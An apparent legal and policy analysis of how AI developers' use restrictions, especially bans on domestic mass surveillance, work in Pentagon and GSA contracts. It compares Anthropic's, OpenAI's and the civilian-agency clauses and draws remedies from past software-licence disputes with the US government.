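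A military that dislikes a lock may keep it in place but set it up so that it protects little. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that Strategic Air Command set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it feared not having the codes in time, and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the locks were in place for years but protected very little. An inspector would need to check how a military had configured an AI safeguard, as well as whether it was installed.

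A permissive action link is a lock that checks whether someone with authority has approved an event that almost never happens. It is a reasonable model for limiting autonomous weapons, since a launch system could require a code from a human before acting on an AI model's output. Surveillance consists of thousands of small requests that nobody could approve one at a time, so the lock is a poor model there. It also restrains only people who don't have the code, so it could stop a rogue unit from using a model against Americans, but not a president who had ordered the surveillance.

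## What do government AI contracts say about use?

For a safeguard to work on a military network, a contract must give someone the right to install it, read its records and change its settings. The contract also sets out what the customer may do with the model. The terms the US government has agreed to, ordered or drafted since 2024 differ widely on both points.

A hypothetical case makes them easier to compare. A unit at a regional military command buys a year of phone-location records from a data broker, covering several million people in the United States. It has no court order and doesn't belong to an intelligence agency. It uses an AI model to find out who regularly spends time near its bases, where those people live and whom they meet, hoping to spot threats. The example assumes that all this is lawful, because otherwise the law would forbid it regardless of the contract. For the civilian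 clause in the last two rows, a civilian agency does the same thing.

| Terms | Do they forbid the analysis? | Who decides first? | Who outside the unit might know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work | Almost certainly | The Pentagon | The prime contractor |
| "Any lawful use", as the Pentagon ordered in January 2026 | No | The Pentagon | Nobody, unless the contract adds a right to look |
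| OpenAI's agreement, first wording | Probably not | The Pentagon | OpenAI, through its filters and cleared staff |
| OpenAI's agreement, as amended | Yes, if the unit means to track Americans | The Pentagon, though OpenAI sets its own filters | OpenAI, in the same way |
| Civilian clause, March 2026 draft | No | The agency | The supplier's staff, but only by accident |
| Civilian clause, final version | Depends on the supplier's own terms and whether the clause overrides them | The agency | The supplier's staff, if their work requires access |

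### Anthropic's policy, and the exceptions it offered

The companies that brought Claude to the Pentagon agreed to a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and tracking several million people's phones would almost certainly break it. But if a unit searched the same location data for a dozen named suspects, its lawyers could argue that this wasn't "mass" surveillance, even though the model would have processed everyone's movements to find them. The Pentagon would probably be the first to rule on that argument, as Emil Michael did on the use of Claude in the Maduro raid.

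Anthropic worded its policy as a limit on a product. Users agree to avoid certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in an email to Michael on 15 January 2026, writing that his proposed guardrails came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from second-guessing the Pentagon about its operations. A military may accept a product limit more easily than a moral one, since it already respects load limits on aircraft. But the wording fits the hypothetical poorly, because Anthropic would object even if Claude could analyse the location records very well.

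The Pentagon's complaint about an "approval role" grew out of a concession. Michael traced it to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders raised the idea of real-time calls for exceptions. The court described this as an offer to permit an exception. Both descriptions are fair. A flat ban gives the supplier no part in an operation, because there are no exceptions to request. If the supplier can waive the ban case by case, refusing a waiver looks like vetoing the operation.

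The parties could have avoided the phone calls by writing the exceptions down in advance, starting with the missile and drone attacks Michael raised. They could also have let a senior Pentagon official grant an exception and tell Anthropic afterwards. In the location-records case, a call would do little harm, since a unit with a year of old data can wait a day for an answer. Anthropic would also learn what the customer wanted to do, which it otherwise has no reliable way to find out, though the unit might prefer not to ask for that reason.

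Amodei and Michael kept exchanging draft language until 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the supply-chain-risk designation. That morning Michael wrote "we are very close here" in a message that apparently had updated contract language attached. The court's account of the emails doesn't include the draft clauses, so it's unclear how close the two men had come to agreeing on surveillance. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

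### An order to buy for "any lawful use"

Hegseth gave his January order in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, in a subsection on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The District Court quotes the order as requiring "any lawful use" language in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured", so it covers more than the large frontier developers.

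The phrase adds no prohibition to those already in the law, so the hypothetical unit may go ahead. Pentagon lawyers decide whether the analysis is lawful, and nobody has to tell the supplier. If the supplier learns of the analysis anyway and disagrees, it has to show that the use is illegal. Under Anthropic's policy, it would only have to show that the use was mass surveillance.

The memorandum instructs the Pentagon's own staff and binds a supplier only once its wording appears in that supplier's contract. This is presumably why the Pentagon spent months asking Anthropic to agree to that wording. A defence acquisition rule could replace this bargaining with a standard clause. When officials and companies write the contract language themselves, they can combine the same wording with very different terms. OpenAI's agreement is the best-documented example.

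### How OpenAI's surveillance clause changed in three days

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes" but adds limits. OpenAI published the main passages the next day.

The first version of the surveillance wording requires intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment (which protects against unreasonable searches), several other legal authorities, and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". "U.S. persons" roughly means citizens and permanent residents.

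The hypothetical unit's lawyers could get around this ban fairly easily. They could describe the project as protecting bases, which is arguably not an intelligence activity, and argue that records anyone can buy are not private. A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring also seems to allow monitoring with some constraint, such as a time limit on keeping the results. And because the ban ends by referring to existing legal authorities, it probably doesn't cover a project that those authorities allow.

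Critics said domestic mass surveillance was still a real risk under the deal, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In remarks published by TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. OpenAI had first responded that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract made this explicit. But the contract passages OpenAI had published never mention mass surveillance and mostly commit the Pentagon to laws that already bind it.

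Restating the law in a contract still has some value, because it makes illegal use a breach of contract, which gives the supplier grounds to terminate that it might not otherwise have. But it does not restrict lawful uses that the supplier finds unacceptable, which was the problem Amodei had raised.

The agreement also led some ChatGPT users to cancel their accounts and move to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported. Sam Altman went back to Michael, and on 2 March OpenAI announced new wording. Under the new wording, nobody shall "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The two sides had agreed on the text but had not formally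 signed it when Axios reported on it the next day.

The amendment is a much more serious obstacle for the hypothetical unit. The unit bought the records and wants to know where Americans live and whom they meet, so the second sentence closely describes its project. The Decoder also read the amendment as covering analysis of purchased data. The unit's lawyers would have three arguments left.

The first gap is in the word "intentionally". If the unit says it is looking for foreign agents, it can claim that the records of millions of Americans merely came in the same file. The unit foresees that the model will process Americans' movements, but that isn't its aim. A contract that said "knowingly" would cover this. So would one that forbade the model to process bulk location records of people in the United States, whatever the motive. An auditor could check that rule from a log without deciding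 what anyone intended. The rule would also stop harmless work, such as estimating how many people had left a town before a hurricane, so the parties would need to list some exceptions.

The unit wants to know where the device owners live, and a home address usually identifies somebody. This makes it a weaker argument to say that the records are neither personal nor identifiable because they carry device numbers instead of names.

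The third argument matters most for determining what the Pentagon conceded. The amendment opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which the unit's lawyers could take to mean that it forbids only what the law already forbids. On that reading, the words about purchased data would have almost no effect. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect, which favours a stricter reading in which the amendment also rules out some lawful analysis. The Pentagon would then have given OpenAI a restriction much like the one it had just refused to give Anthropic. However, a dispute about a classified project might never reach a court, and the Pentagon would apply its own reading in the meantime.

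Altman also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement (The Intercept, 2026). A limit on who can use the services is far easier to enforce than a limit on what they are used for, because OpenAI can refuse to open an account for an agency but has to infer a purpose from prompts. This limit wouldn't cover the hypothetical unit, which belongs to a regional command. The two sentences of new contract language that OpenAI published don't include it either, so it may not be part of the contract.

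The episode is some evidence that a developer can tighten its terms after reaching an agreement. But this developer did so very early, and probably before the models were in classified use, since the Pentagon was still testing them as replacements for Claude in June.

### Fixed law or changing law?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the limits. This matters because some of those policies are the Pentagon's own, which it can rewrite without asking Congress.

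A developer gains by tying a contract's limits to the law as it stands at signing, and loses almost nothing. Under a contract that followed the law as it changed, the limits would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed a directive that had restricted the project of the military unit using the model. The contract would also become stricter if Congress banned the purchase of location records, but the unit would have to obey that statute anyway.

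The published wording supports OpenAI's claim only in part. It cites the 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but only for a requirement to test such systems. The limit on using OpenAI's models to "independently direct" autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and it gives no date for those rules. If the policy stopped requiring human control in some situation, the limit would seem to no longer apply there. The surveillance passages name statutes of 1947 and 1978, but those years don't fix the statutes' content, since Congress has amended both many times. The amendment refers to "applicable laws", which most naturally means the laws in force when somebody uses the model. Another passage of the contract may confirm OpenAI's claim.

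OpenAI's stated red line on weapons is broader than the clause, since it rules out directing autonomous weapons systems altogether. The company relies on where the model runs to fill the gap, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which OpenAI doesn't supply. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a dependable data link, which could send images to a model in the cloud and act on the reply.

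### Who sets the filters?

Under the agreement, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the software that filters and monitors requests to its models. In principle, OpenAI could write a classifier that blocks large files of phone coordinates and switch it on without the Pentagon's consent. OpenAI says other developers, by contrast, have loosened their models' guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a reasonable description of Claude Gov.

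OpenAI's discretion also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, but it had no technical means of exercising one. A supplier that runs the filters on a live service can block requests, and a faulty update could block a legitimate one in the middle of an operation. If the Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, technical control can't have been its main objection. It may have cared more about the principle that the military can use a model for all lawful purposes, which OpenAI had accepted. Unpublished terms may also restrict what OpenAI can do with its filters. Or the Pentagon may have been reacting mainly to Anthropic's public criticism, as the District Court found when it ruled on the designation.

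In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". This criticism may be partly fair to the classifiers, because mass surveillance is hard to recognise from individual requests. The cleared staff could be more useful. OpenAI says that its engineers will work alongside government users and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", a phrase it doesn't define. A researcher who reads suspicious requests could recognise the location-records project, while one who only advises on model updates probably couldn't. Clearance also requires secrecy, so a researcher who recognised the project could discuss it only with others cleared to know about it.

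Brown thought the amendment had fixed the wording, but he still wrote that the world shouldn't have to depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, expects layers of secrecy to keep outsiders from learning what military AI does in war.

### xAI, Google and the offer of equal terms

If xAI's agreement for classified work has no restrictions, as reported, the hypothetical unit could use Grok for its project as long as it was lawful, and xAI would have no contractual ground to object. If officials followed the January memorandum, any contract with Google for classified work also allows any lawful use. OpenAI's agreement contains nearly the same wording, so that wording isn't enough to tell whether Google runs its own filters or has a clause on purchased data.

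OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. It also said the Pentagon planned a working group of leading developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. If several suppliers adopted the amended surveillance clause, the unit couldn't avoid it by switching models. However, a developer that wants to please the Pentagon has little reason to ask for a restriction it doesn't need.

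### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration has tried to settle these questions with one standard clause. The first public version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the supplier. But it would not have required the supplier to retrain its model or alter the weights.

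If a civilian agency had run the location-records project under this draft, the clause would have overridden a ban on surveillance in the supplier's usage policy, and the supplier would have had to remove any filter that enforced the ban. A refusal that the model had learned in training could have stayed, because removing it might take retraining. The draft therefore came close to writing the threshold argument into federal contracts, since it left developers only the limits they had built into the weights before delivery. However, an agency and a supplier could agree to change the licence terms for a particular order, so a supplier that the agency badly wanted could still ask for a restriction.

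GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The revision narrowed the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the change.

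The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before formally changing them. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, and that officials may add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

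The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause still overrides conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier's ban on surveillance plainly conflicts with a licence for any lawful purpose, so the clause would override it, but the ban could still apply under a narrower licence.

Another term requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. GSA had wanted to forbid refusals based on suppliers' policies, so it seems to distinguish between guardrails that protect the government, for example from unreliable answers, and guardrails that restrict it. The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems.

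The earlier drafts also required suppliers to follow "unbiased AI principles", a requirement that Jessica Tillipman calls technically and contractually unworkable in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The final version drops most of this requirement, but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text still left an official a little room to "force the hand of a vendor". For instance, an official might describe a model's refusal to track protesters as ideological.

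GSA removed Claude from its AI platform within hours of Trump's order in February. On 27 October, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its purchasing agreement with Anthropic. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that agencies get 40% off usage charges for Claude models with no minimum purchase. Civilian agencies thus got easier terms for buying Claude in the same month that the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude.

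### Who may look at the prompts?

A developer that hosts its own model can read what the customer sends, but a contract may forbid this. GSA's March draft required suppliers to handle government data, including prompts, answers and usage logs, with "eyes off". Their staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each time they did. An employee who browsed the prompts for signs of mass surveillance might therefore have broken the contract.

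The draft did require a system that worked through several steps to summarise them and show where its information came from. But those records were for the government, as were all the notices the draft required, including a report of a security incident within 72 hours and 30 days' warning before a change of service provider. The government had no duty to tell the supplier about a change in how it used the model.

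The final clause adds a definition of "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, or support an inference about its nonpublic activities, even if no single record would do so alone. The definition resembles a test that Tillipman proposed in July. There is a good security reason for it, since a spy who found out that one command had sent 5,000 queries about a single port would learn something valuable without reading any of them.

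Unfortunately, a developer would look for the same patterns to detect a breach. A sudden run of requests to match addresses and coordinates might be the only sign of the location-records project. The final clause lets hosting, support and security companies access government data only as far as the contract requires. A developer that wants to enforce a usage restriction should therefore get the contract to list monitoring as part of the service. The contract should also name who may read a suspicious request and which official they should tell. OpenAI says hosting lets it verify compliance independently, but the contract wording it has published contains no right to inspect anything.

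### What does the prime contractor have to pass on?

A developer that sells through a prime contractor depends on it to pass on the developer's restrictions to the government. The government also requires the prime contractor to pass government terms down to the developer, a practice called flowdown. GSA's March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every AI provider in the chain, including companies that had no contract with the government.

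A prime contractor could easily have made two incompatible promises, assuring the developer that nobody would use the model for mass surveillance and the government that no supplier's policy would interfere with a lawful use. The clause would have settled the conflict between the government and the contractor, but it couldn't have released the contractor from its promise to the developer, who might then have refused to supply the next model.

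PSC called the flowdown duties in the June draft unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights and may never learn which contractors use them. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship." The final clause largely adopts this view, as its duties flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

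A developer in Anthropic's position on the classified network delivers a model and never sees a prompt. If the same definition applied there, the developer might not count as a subcontractor. It would then have less paperwork, but the prime contractor would be the only company that both owed duties to the government and could see how the government used the model. Under the civilian clause, the prime contractor must report material violations to the government's contracting officer within 72 hours.

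A developer can ask for more in its own contract with the prime contractor. It could require the prime contractor to copy the restriction word for word into the government contract, to report suspected breaches to the developer as far as secrecy rules allow, and to refuse conflicting terms unless the developer agrees to them. The last requirement would have mattered most after Hegseth's January order. Because these terms would oblige the prime contractor to report on the government, its best customer, and perhaps to turn down government work, it would probably agree only if it had no comparable model to offer instead.

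## What can a supplier do if the government breaks a use restriction?

No AI developer seems to have sued the US government for breaking a use restriction in a binding contract. The best guide is therefore a handful of disputes about ordinary software, in which agencies made more copies than their licences allowed.

Bitmanagement, a German company, sold the US Navy a program for viewing three-dimensional models of its bases. In 2012 the Navy switched to a licence that let it install the program on any number of computers, as long as no more than 20 people used it at once. Both sides agreed that a tracking program called Flexera would enforce this limit. The Navy then made the software available on more than 429,000 computers, but Flexera did not enforce the limit. Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and asked for $200 a copy, or $85.9 million. The courts found that the Navy had infringed Bitmanagement's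 copyright and awarded the company $154,400, about 36 cents a copy (Stark, 2025, *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*). The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, upheld that sum in January 2025, after more than eight years of litigation and two rounds of appeals (Wilson, 2025, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*).

A developer with a model on a classified network would have a harder case. The Navy's use of the software wasn't secret, and the court only had to count copies and users, not decide what anyone was using the software for.

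### How would the supplier find out?

In 2013 the Pentagon licensed a data-sharing program called TETRA from a company named 4DD, which charged by the processor core. The program could detect unauthorised copying, but turning that feature on would have created a security risk on the Pentagon's networks, so the government had to monitor its own use. Within five months, 4DD learned that the government had exceeded its licence. It later asked for payment for an estimated 68 extra cores, and the two sides settled on 168 cores and about $1.7 million. During the negotiations, an official ordered the deletion of every copy at a government test centre, and nobody told 4DD that those copies had existed.

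4DD discovered the deletion only after it sued. According to Hughes (2026), the trial court in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* found that the real excess was 290,334 cores, more than 4,000 times 4DD's first estimate. The court imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions for the destroyed evidence and drew inferences against the government.

CiyaSoft had similar trouble with the Army, which paid it $96,800 in 2010 for 20 copies of a program that translates between English and Dari. The company normally required each copy to register online so that it could refuse a second installation. It dropped this requirement because the Army's secure computers in Afghanistan had no internet connection. The licence instead required the Army to send a list of installations. In *Appeals of CiyaSoft Corporation*, McNulty found that the Army never sent the list.

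CiyaSoft grew suspicious because one copy was registered online from two computers and strangers began asking for technical support. It emailed a contracting officer who had left at the end of his tour. The Army eventually replied that it had searched its network and found no copies. CiyaSoft claimed $17.9 million, assuming that 3,700 interpreters had unlicensed copies, but it could confirm only four installations.

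Both companies gave up a technical control because the customer's network was closed, and both then relied on the customer to report on itself. Anthropic is in a similar position with Claude Gov. The Army later argued that CiyaSoft had caused its own loss by removing online registration. McNulty (2022), in *Appeal of CiyaSoft Corporation*, rejected this because a supplier has no duty to guard against a breach before there is any sign of one. A developer should therefore not lose its claim because it adapted its model to a closed network. But a prohibited prompt may leave no trace unless somebody logs it, unlike an illicit copy of software, which leaves a file on a disk.

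### Who can bring a claim, and under what terms?

Most federal purchases fall under the Contract Disputes Act. A contractor must first send its claim to the contracting officer, the official with authority to bind the government, and must certify any claim above $100,000. If the officer denies the claim, the contractor has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

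The claim has to state its basis and amount clearly. CiyaSoft's first attempt failed because nobody had signed the certification, and McNulty dismissed one alleged breach because the second claim barely mentioned it. A developer that had only heard a rumour about a classified project would struggle to describe what happened, let alone calculate the amount it was owed.

A subcontractor can't use this procedure, because the Act gives it only to the company that holds the government contract (the prime contractor). The prime contractor can bring a claim on the subcontractor's behalf, but generally only if it would owe the subcontractor something, and it may be reluctant to sue its best customer. The subcontractor can sue the prime contractor for breaking its promises to the subcontractor. However, if the prime contractor only promised to copy a restriction into the government contract, and did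 so, it has kept its promise even if the agency ignores the restriction.

A supplier that sells through a reseller can still sue the government directly for copyright infringement, as Bitmanagement and 4DD both did. Anthropic provides Claude on the Pentagon's classified network through Palantir and others, so a copyright claim might be the only claim it could bring directly against the government.

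The type of agreement also matters. The most common route for federal AI purchases treats a model as ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The government's policy is to accept a supplier's customary public licence if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. This policy helped CiyaSoft. Its licence arrived in the box with the discs, and the contracting officer never saw it. In 2018 the board still held that the licence bound the Army, because the officer had a duty to ask about the terms. According to Federal News Network, the board found that the Army had breached the licence by installing the software on more than one computer and by not providing the list of users.

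CiyaSoft was fortunate to win on this point. *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses* warns suppliers not to rely on licences that users accept with a click, because those users almost certainly have no authority to bind the government. A developer should get the contracting officer to sign a document that contains the usage policy itself. CiyaSoft's win also didn't settle what the licence meant. In 2022 the company and the Army were still disputing whether "single user" meant one person or one computer that several people could share. The meaning of "mass surveillance" would be far more open to dispute.

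An "other transaction" is an agreement outside the ordinary purchasing regulations, which Congress lets the Pentagon use for research and prototypes. Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was one, according to Tillipman. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these agreements, so the supplier has whatever dispute procedure and termination rights it negotiated. A supplier that negotiates carelessly may end up with fewer rights than under an ordinary contract, but one with bargaining power can ask for better ones.

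### Does the supplier have to keep working?

A supplier usually has to keep performing while it disputes a breach by the government. The government's standard terms for commercial purchases, which were part of CiyaSoft's contract, require the contractor to "proceed diligently" until any dispute arising under the contract is resolved. GSA's terms for commercial software licences, adopted in 2018, explicitly require a supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence to keep performing while it pursues its claim. They also bar the supplier from suspending the agency's rights unless the contract allows it.

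A serious enough breach by the government can excuse a contractor from continuing work. But the contractor has to decide whether the breach is serious enough long before a judge does. If it stops work and the judge later disagrees, the contractor is in breach, and the government can charge it for the extra cost of a replacement.

Stopping work wouldn't switch off a model that is already installed, but the developer could withhold technical support and new versions. If the contract requires the developer to provide these, withholding them carries the same risk, so a developer that wants to use the next model as leverage should avoid promising it unconditionally.

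### Why do courts award money instead of stopping the use?

Nobody can sue the United States without the consent of Congress. The Tucker Act gives that consent for contract claims in the Court of Federal Claims, but a supplier can mostly win only money there. Other federal courts generally won't order an agency to honour a contract, because they read the Act as ruling this out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could suspend the orders against Anthropic because the company was challenging the government's power to issue them, not asking the court to enforce a usage policy.

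The Court of Federal Claims can order an agency to change course in a bid protest, which is a lawsuit over how the government awards a contract. Bid protests are little use to most model developers. Percipient.ai, an AI company, complained that an intelligence agency had refused to consider its commercial product for an image-analysis system. Percipient had not bid for the whole contract, and in August 2025 the full Federal Circuit held that it had no standing to protest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Percipient.ai’s Software Protest Blocked by Full Fed. Cir* (2025).

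Copyright law normally lets an owner ask a court to stop an infringement. Section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code removes that option when the infringer is the government, and the owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". Stark quotes an earlier ruling that the government in effect takes "a compulsory, non-exclusive license". The government can therefore do what the licence forbids and pay for it afterwards. This is a tolerable result for a supplier that wanted more revenue, but not for a developer that wanted to prevent the use.

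Section 1498 has a similar rule for patents, which also protects contractors that infringe while working for the government with its authorisation or consent. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit applied it to AeroVironment, whose Mars helicopter for NASA had allegedly infringed a patent. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026) reports that the patent's owners had to seek compensation from the United States rather than the company. The copyright provision also covers contractors, so a developer probably couldn't avoid the limit by suing Palantir instead of the Pentagon for infringement.

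It is also doubtful that a prohibited use would count as infringement. Bitmanagement won because the court treated the tracking requirement as a condition of permission to copy, not just a promise about behaviour. A developer could word its restriction as a condition, but it would still need to identify an unauthorised copy. A lawyer might point to the copy of the weights that a computer makes in working memory when it runs a model, but the trial court in the 4DD case valued copies in working memory at $0. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them.

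### How much would a court award?

Without a comparable price to go on, courts in these cases imagine a negotiation just before the infringement began and ask what the two sides would have agreed. For Bitmanagement, the trial court decided that the Navy would have bought 597 licences for individual users at $200 each and 100 shared licences at $350 each:

597 × $200 + 100 × $350 = $154,400.

The court took the number of users from the Navy's logs, which covered only two of the three years. For the missing year, it used the higher of the two figures, 224. The court found appealing the argument that the Navy had benefited from having the program on so many machines, but Bitmanagement never put a dollar value on that benefit.

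4DD's claim was much larger. At the prices in its licence or its reseller's catalogue, the government would have owed between $3 billion and $5 billion. The trial court awarded $12.7 million. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed that the licence prices weren't binding but set part of the award aside. The trial court had assumed the government had more bargaining power in the imaginary negotiation because it later abandoned the software, but nobody could have foreseen that at the time. *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) suggests that correcting this error could substantially increase 4DD's compensation. Section 1498 still wouldn't allow extra damages for wilful infringement by the government. 4DD has asked the full Federal Circuit to reconsider (Lyskawa, 2026, *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*).

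This method works poorly for a restriction on purpose. If the regional command that used a model to track people through their phone records paid $2 million a year for it (an invented figure), and the project accounted for 0.5% of its requests, a court that priced the use by volume might start at $10,000. The supplier would object that it would have refused permission at any price, but the court assumes a willing seller in the imaginary negotiation. The court also bases compensation on the supplier's loss, not the government's gain. Most of the harm would fall on the people the command tracked, who aren't parties to the contract.

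A leading AI developer would probably do better in the imaginary negotiation than Bitmanagement, whose revenue was falling by about half each year. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic could have argued for a high price because Claude was so hard to replace. But the people who ordered the prohibited use might barely notice the cost, because a permanent federal appropriation called the Judgment Fund pays most awards against the government. Agencies are supposed to repay the fund for awards under the Contract Disputes Act, but generally not for copyright infringement. A copyright lawsuit therefore adds little to L in the earlier p × L model.

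### What if the proof is secret?

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for its carriers. The work ran late and over budget, and in January 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract, blamed the companies and demanded back about $1.35 billion it had paid them. The companies sued, saying the delays were partly the government's fault because it had not shared what it knew about stealth technology from earlier programmes.

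The government replied that a trial on this question would expose military secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that if secrecy prevents a court from judging a plausible defence, the court should leave both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. The companies kept the $1.35 billion and received nothing more. They settled the dispute in 2014 by giving the Navy about $400 million in aircraft and other benefits.

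The ruling happened to protect the companies because they were holding the money. If a court did the same in a dispute over a classified AI model, the developer would keep the Pentagon's payments and the Pentagon would keep the model. The ruling doesn't strictly cover that case, because it concerned a contractor's defence against a government claim. But a supplier that brings its own claim will probably lose if it needs privileged evidence to prove the breach.

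A case can sometimes continue after the government invokes the state secrets privilege. The head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and a court can review the claim. Judges can also hear some classified evidence with lawyers who hold security clearances. But a developer that doesn't know what happened on the network may not know which documents to ask for.

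### What can a supplier do without going to court?

The supplier can end the agreement if the agreement allows it. In ordinary federal contracts, only the government has a general right to terminate whenever it chooses. A licence with an end date makes it simpler for the supplier to leave, but an agency that kept running the model after that date would again owe only money.

A supplier can decline to renew the contract without proving a breach or explaining its suspicions to a judge, so secrecy isn't an obstacle. But the government may respond by excluding the supplier. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations complain that the Pentagon turned a dispute with Anthropic over commercial terms into a finding of supply-chain risk.

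Publicity has a better record of changing contract terms quickly than litigation does. Critics and departing customers got OpenAI to amend its surveillance clause within days, while CiyaSoft was still arguing about damages eight years after its first claim. But OpenAI's critics could work from published contract language. If a developer's employee with a security clearance learned of a prohibited use on a classified network, they could go to prison for describing it to a journalist.

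### Which stronger clauses could an agency lawfully accept?

Better clauses could remove several of these obstacles, and US law permits more of them than the Pentagon is likely to want.

| Clause | Obstacle it addresses | Can a US agency agree to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by a cleared outsider | The supplier can't see or prove a breach | Yes, though the agency controls access to secrets |
| Cleared arbitrator | Secrecy and delay | Yes if advisory; if binding, only under agency guidelines and with a maximum award |
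| Automatic suspension | The supplier must keep performing | Probably, if the contract says so expressly |
| Prime contractor's duty to report | The supplier has no contract with the government | The companies can agree to it themselves, but need permission to share secrets |
| Fixed payment for each breach | Damages are too small | Possibly, if the sum is a reasonable estimate and the agency has the funds |

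Audits are the least unusual option, since GSA's 2018 licence terms already assume that suppliers may audit an agency's use of software at their own expense. On a classified network, the auditor would need a clearance, and courts give the executive branch wide discretion over who gets one. The agency could therefore defeat an audit clause by never clearing an auditor, so the contract should specify what happens if the agency refuses access.

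Federal law allows agencies to use binding arbitration, but an agency must first issue guidelines in consultation with the Attorney General, and each agreement must cap the award. An advisory ruling is easier to arrange. The parties to an "other transaction" can design their own procedure, so these agreements are probably the best place to try an arbitrator with a security clearance who can read the logs and decide within weeks.

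A clause providing for automatic suspension would directly address the rule that a supplier must keep performing, because GSA's terms let a supplier suspend an agency's rights where the contract permits it. The clause has to be consistent with any other promises in the contract. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked something that "any lawful use" allowed, and the published wording doesn't settle this. Purchasing rules also forbid agencies to contract out the command of military forces, and the Pentagon could argue that a supplier with discretion to halt an operation comes close to exercising such command. A suspension would be easier to defend if it followed from an independent finding and affected only future updates.

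Agencies can't accept unlimited liability, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. A fixed payment for a breach would have to be a fair estimate of the supplier's loss and not a punishment, which is a problem when the supplier loses almost no money.

The most promising arrangement would combine several of these clauses. In the case of the regional command, a cleared auditor would examine the logs and find that the model had processed millions of Americans' location records. The auditor would tell the developer only that a breach had occurred, without naming the unit or the operation. The contract would then let the developer withhold new versions until the auditor confirmed that the project had stopped. The developer could also withhold them if the government refused the auditor access for, say, 60 days. The developer wouldn't need to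 prove anything in court, and the copy already on the network would keep working, so no operation would fail halfway through.

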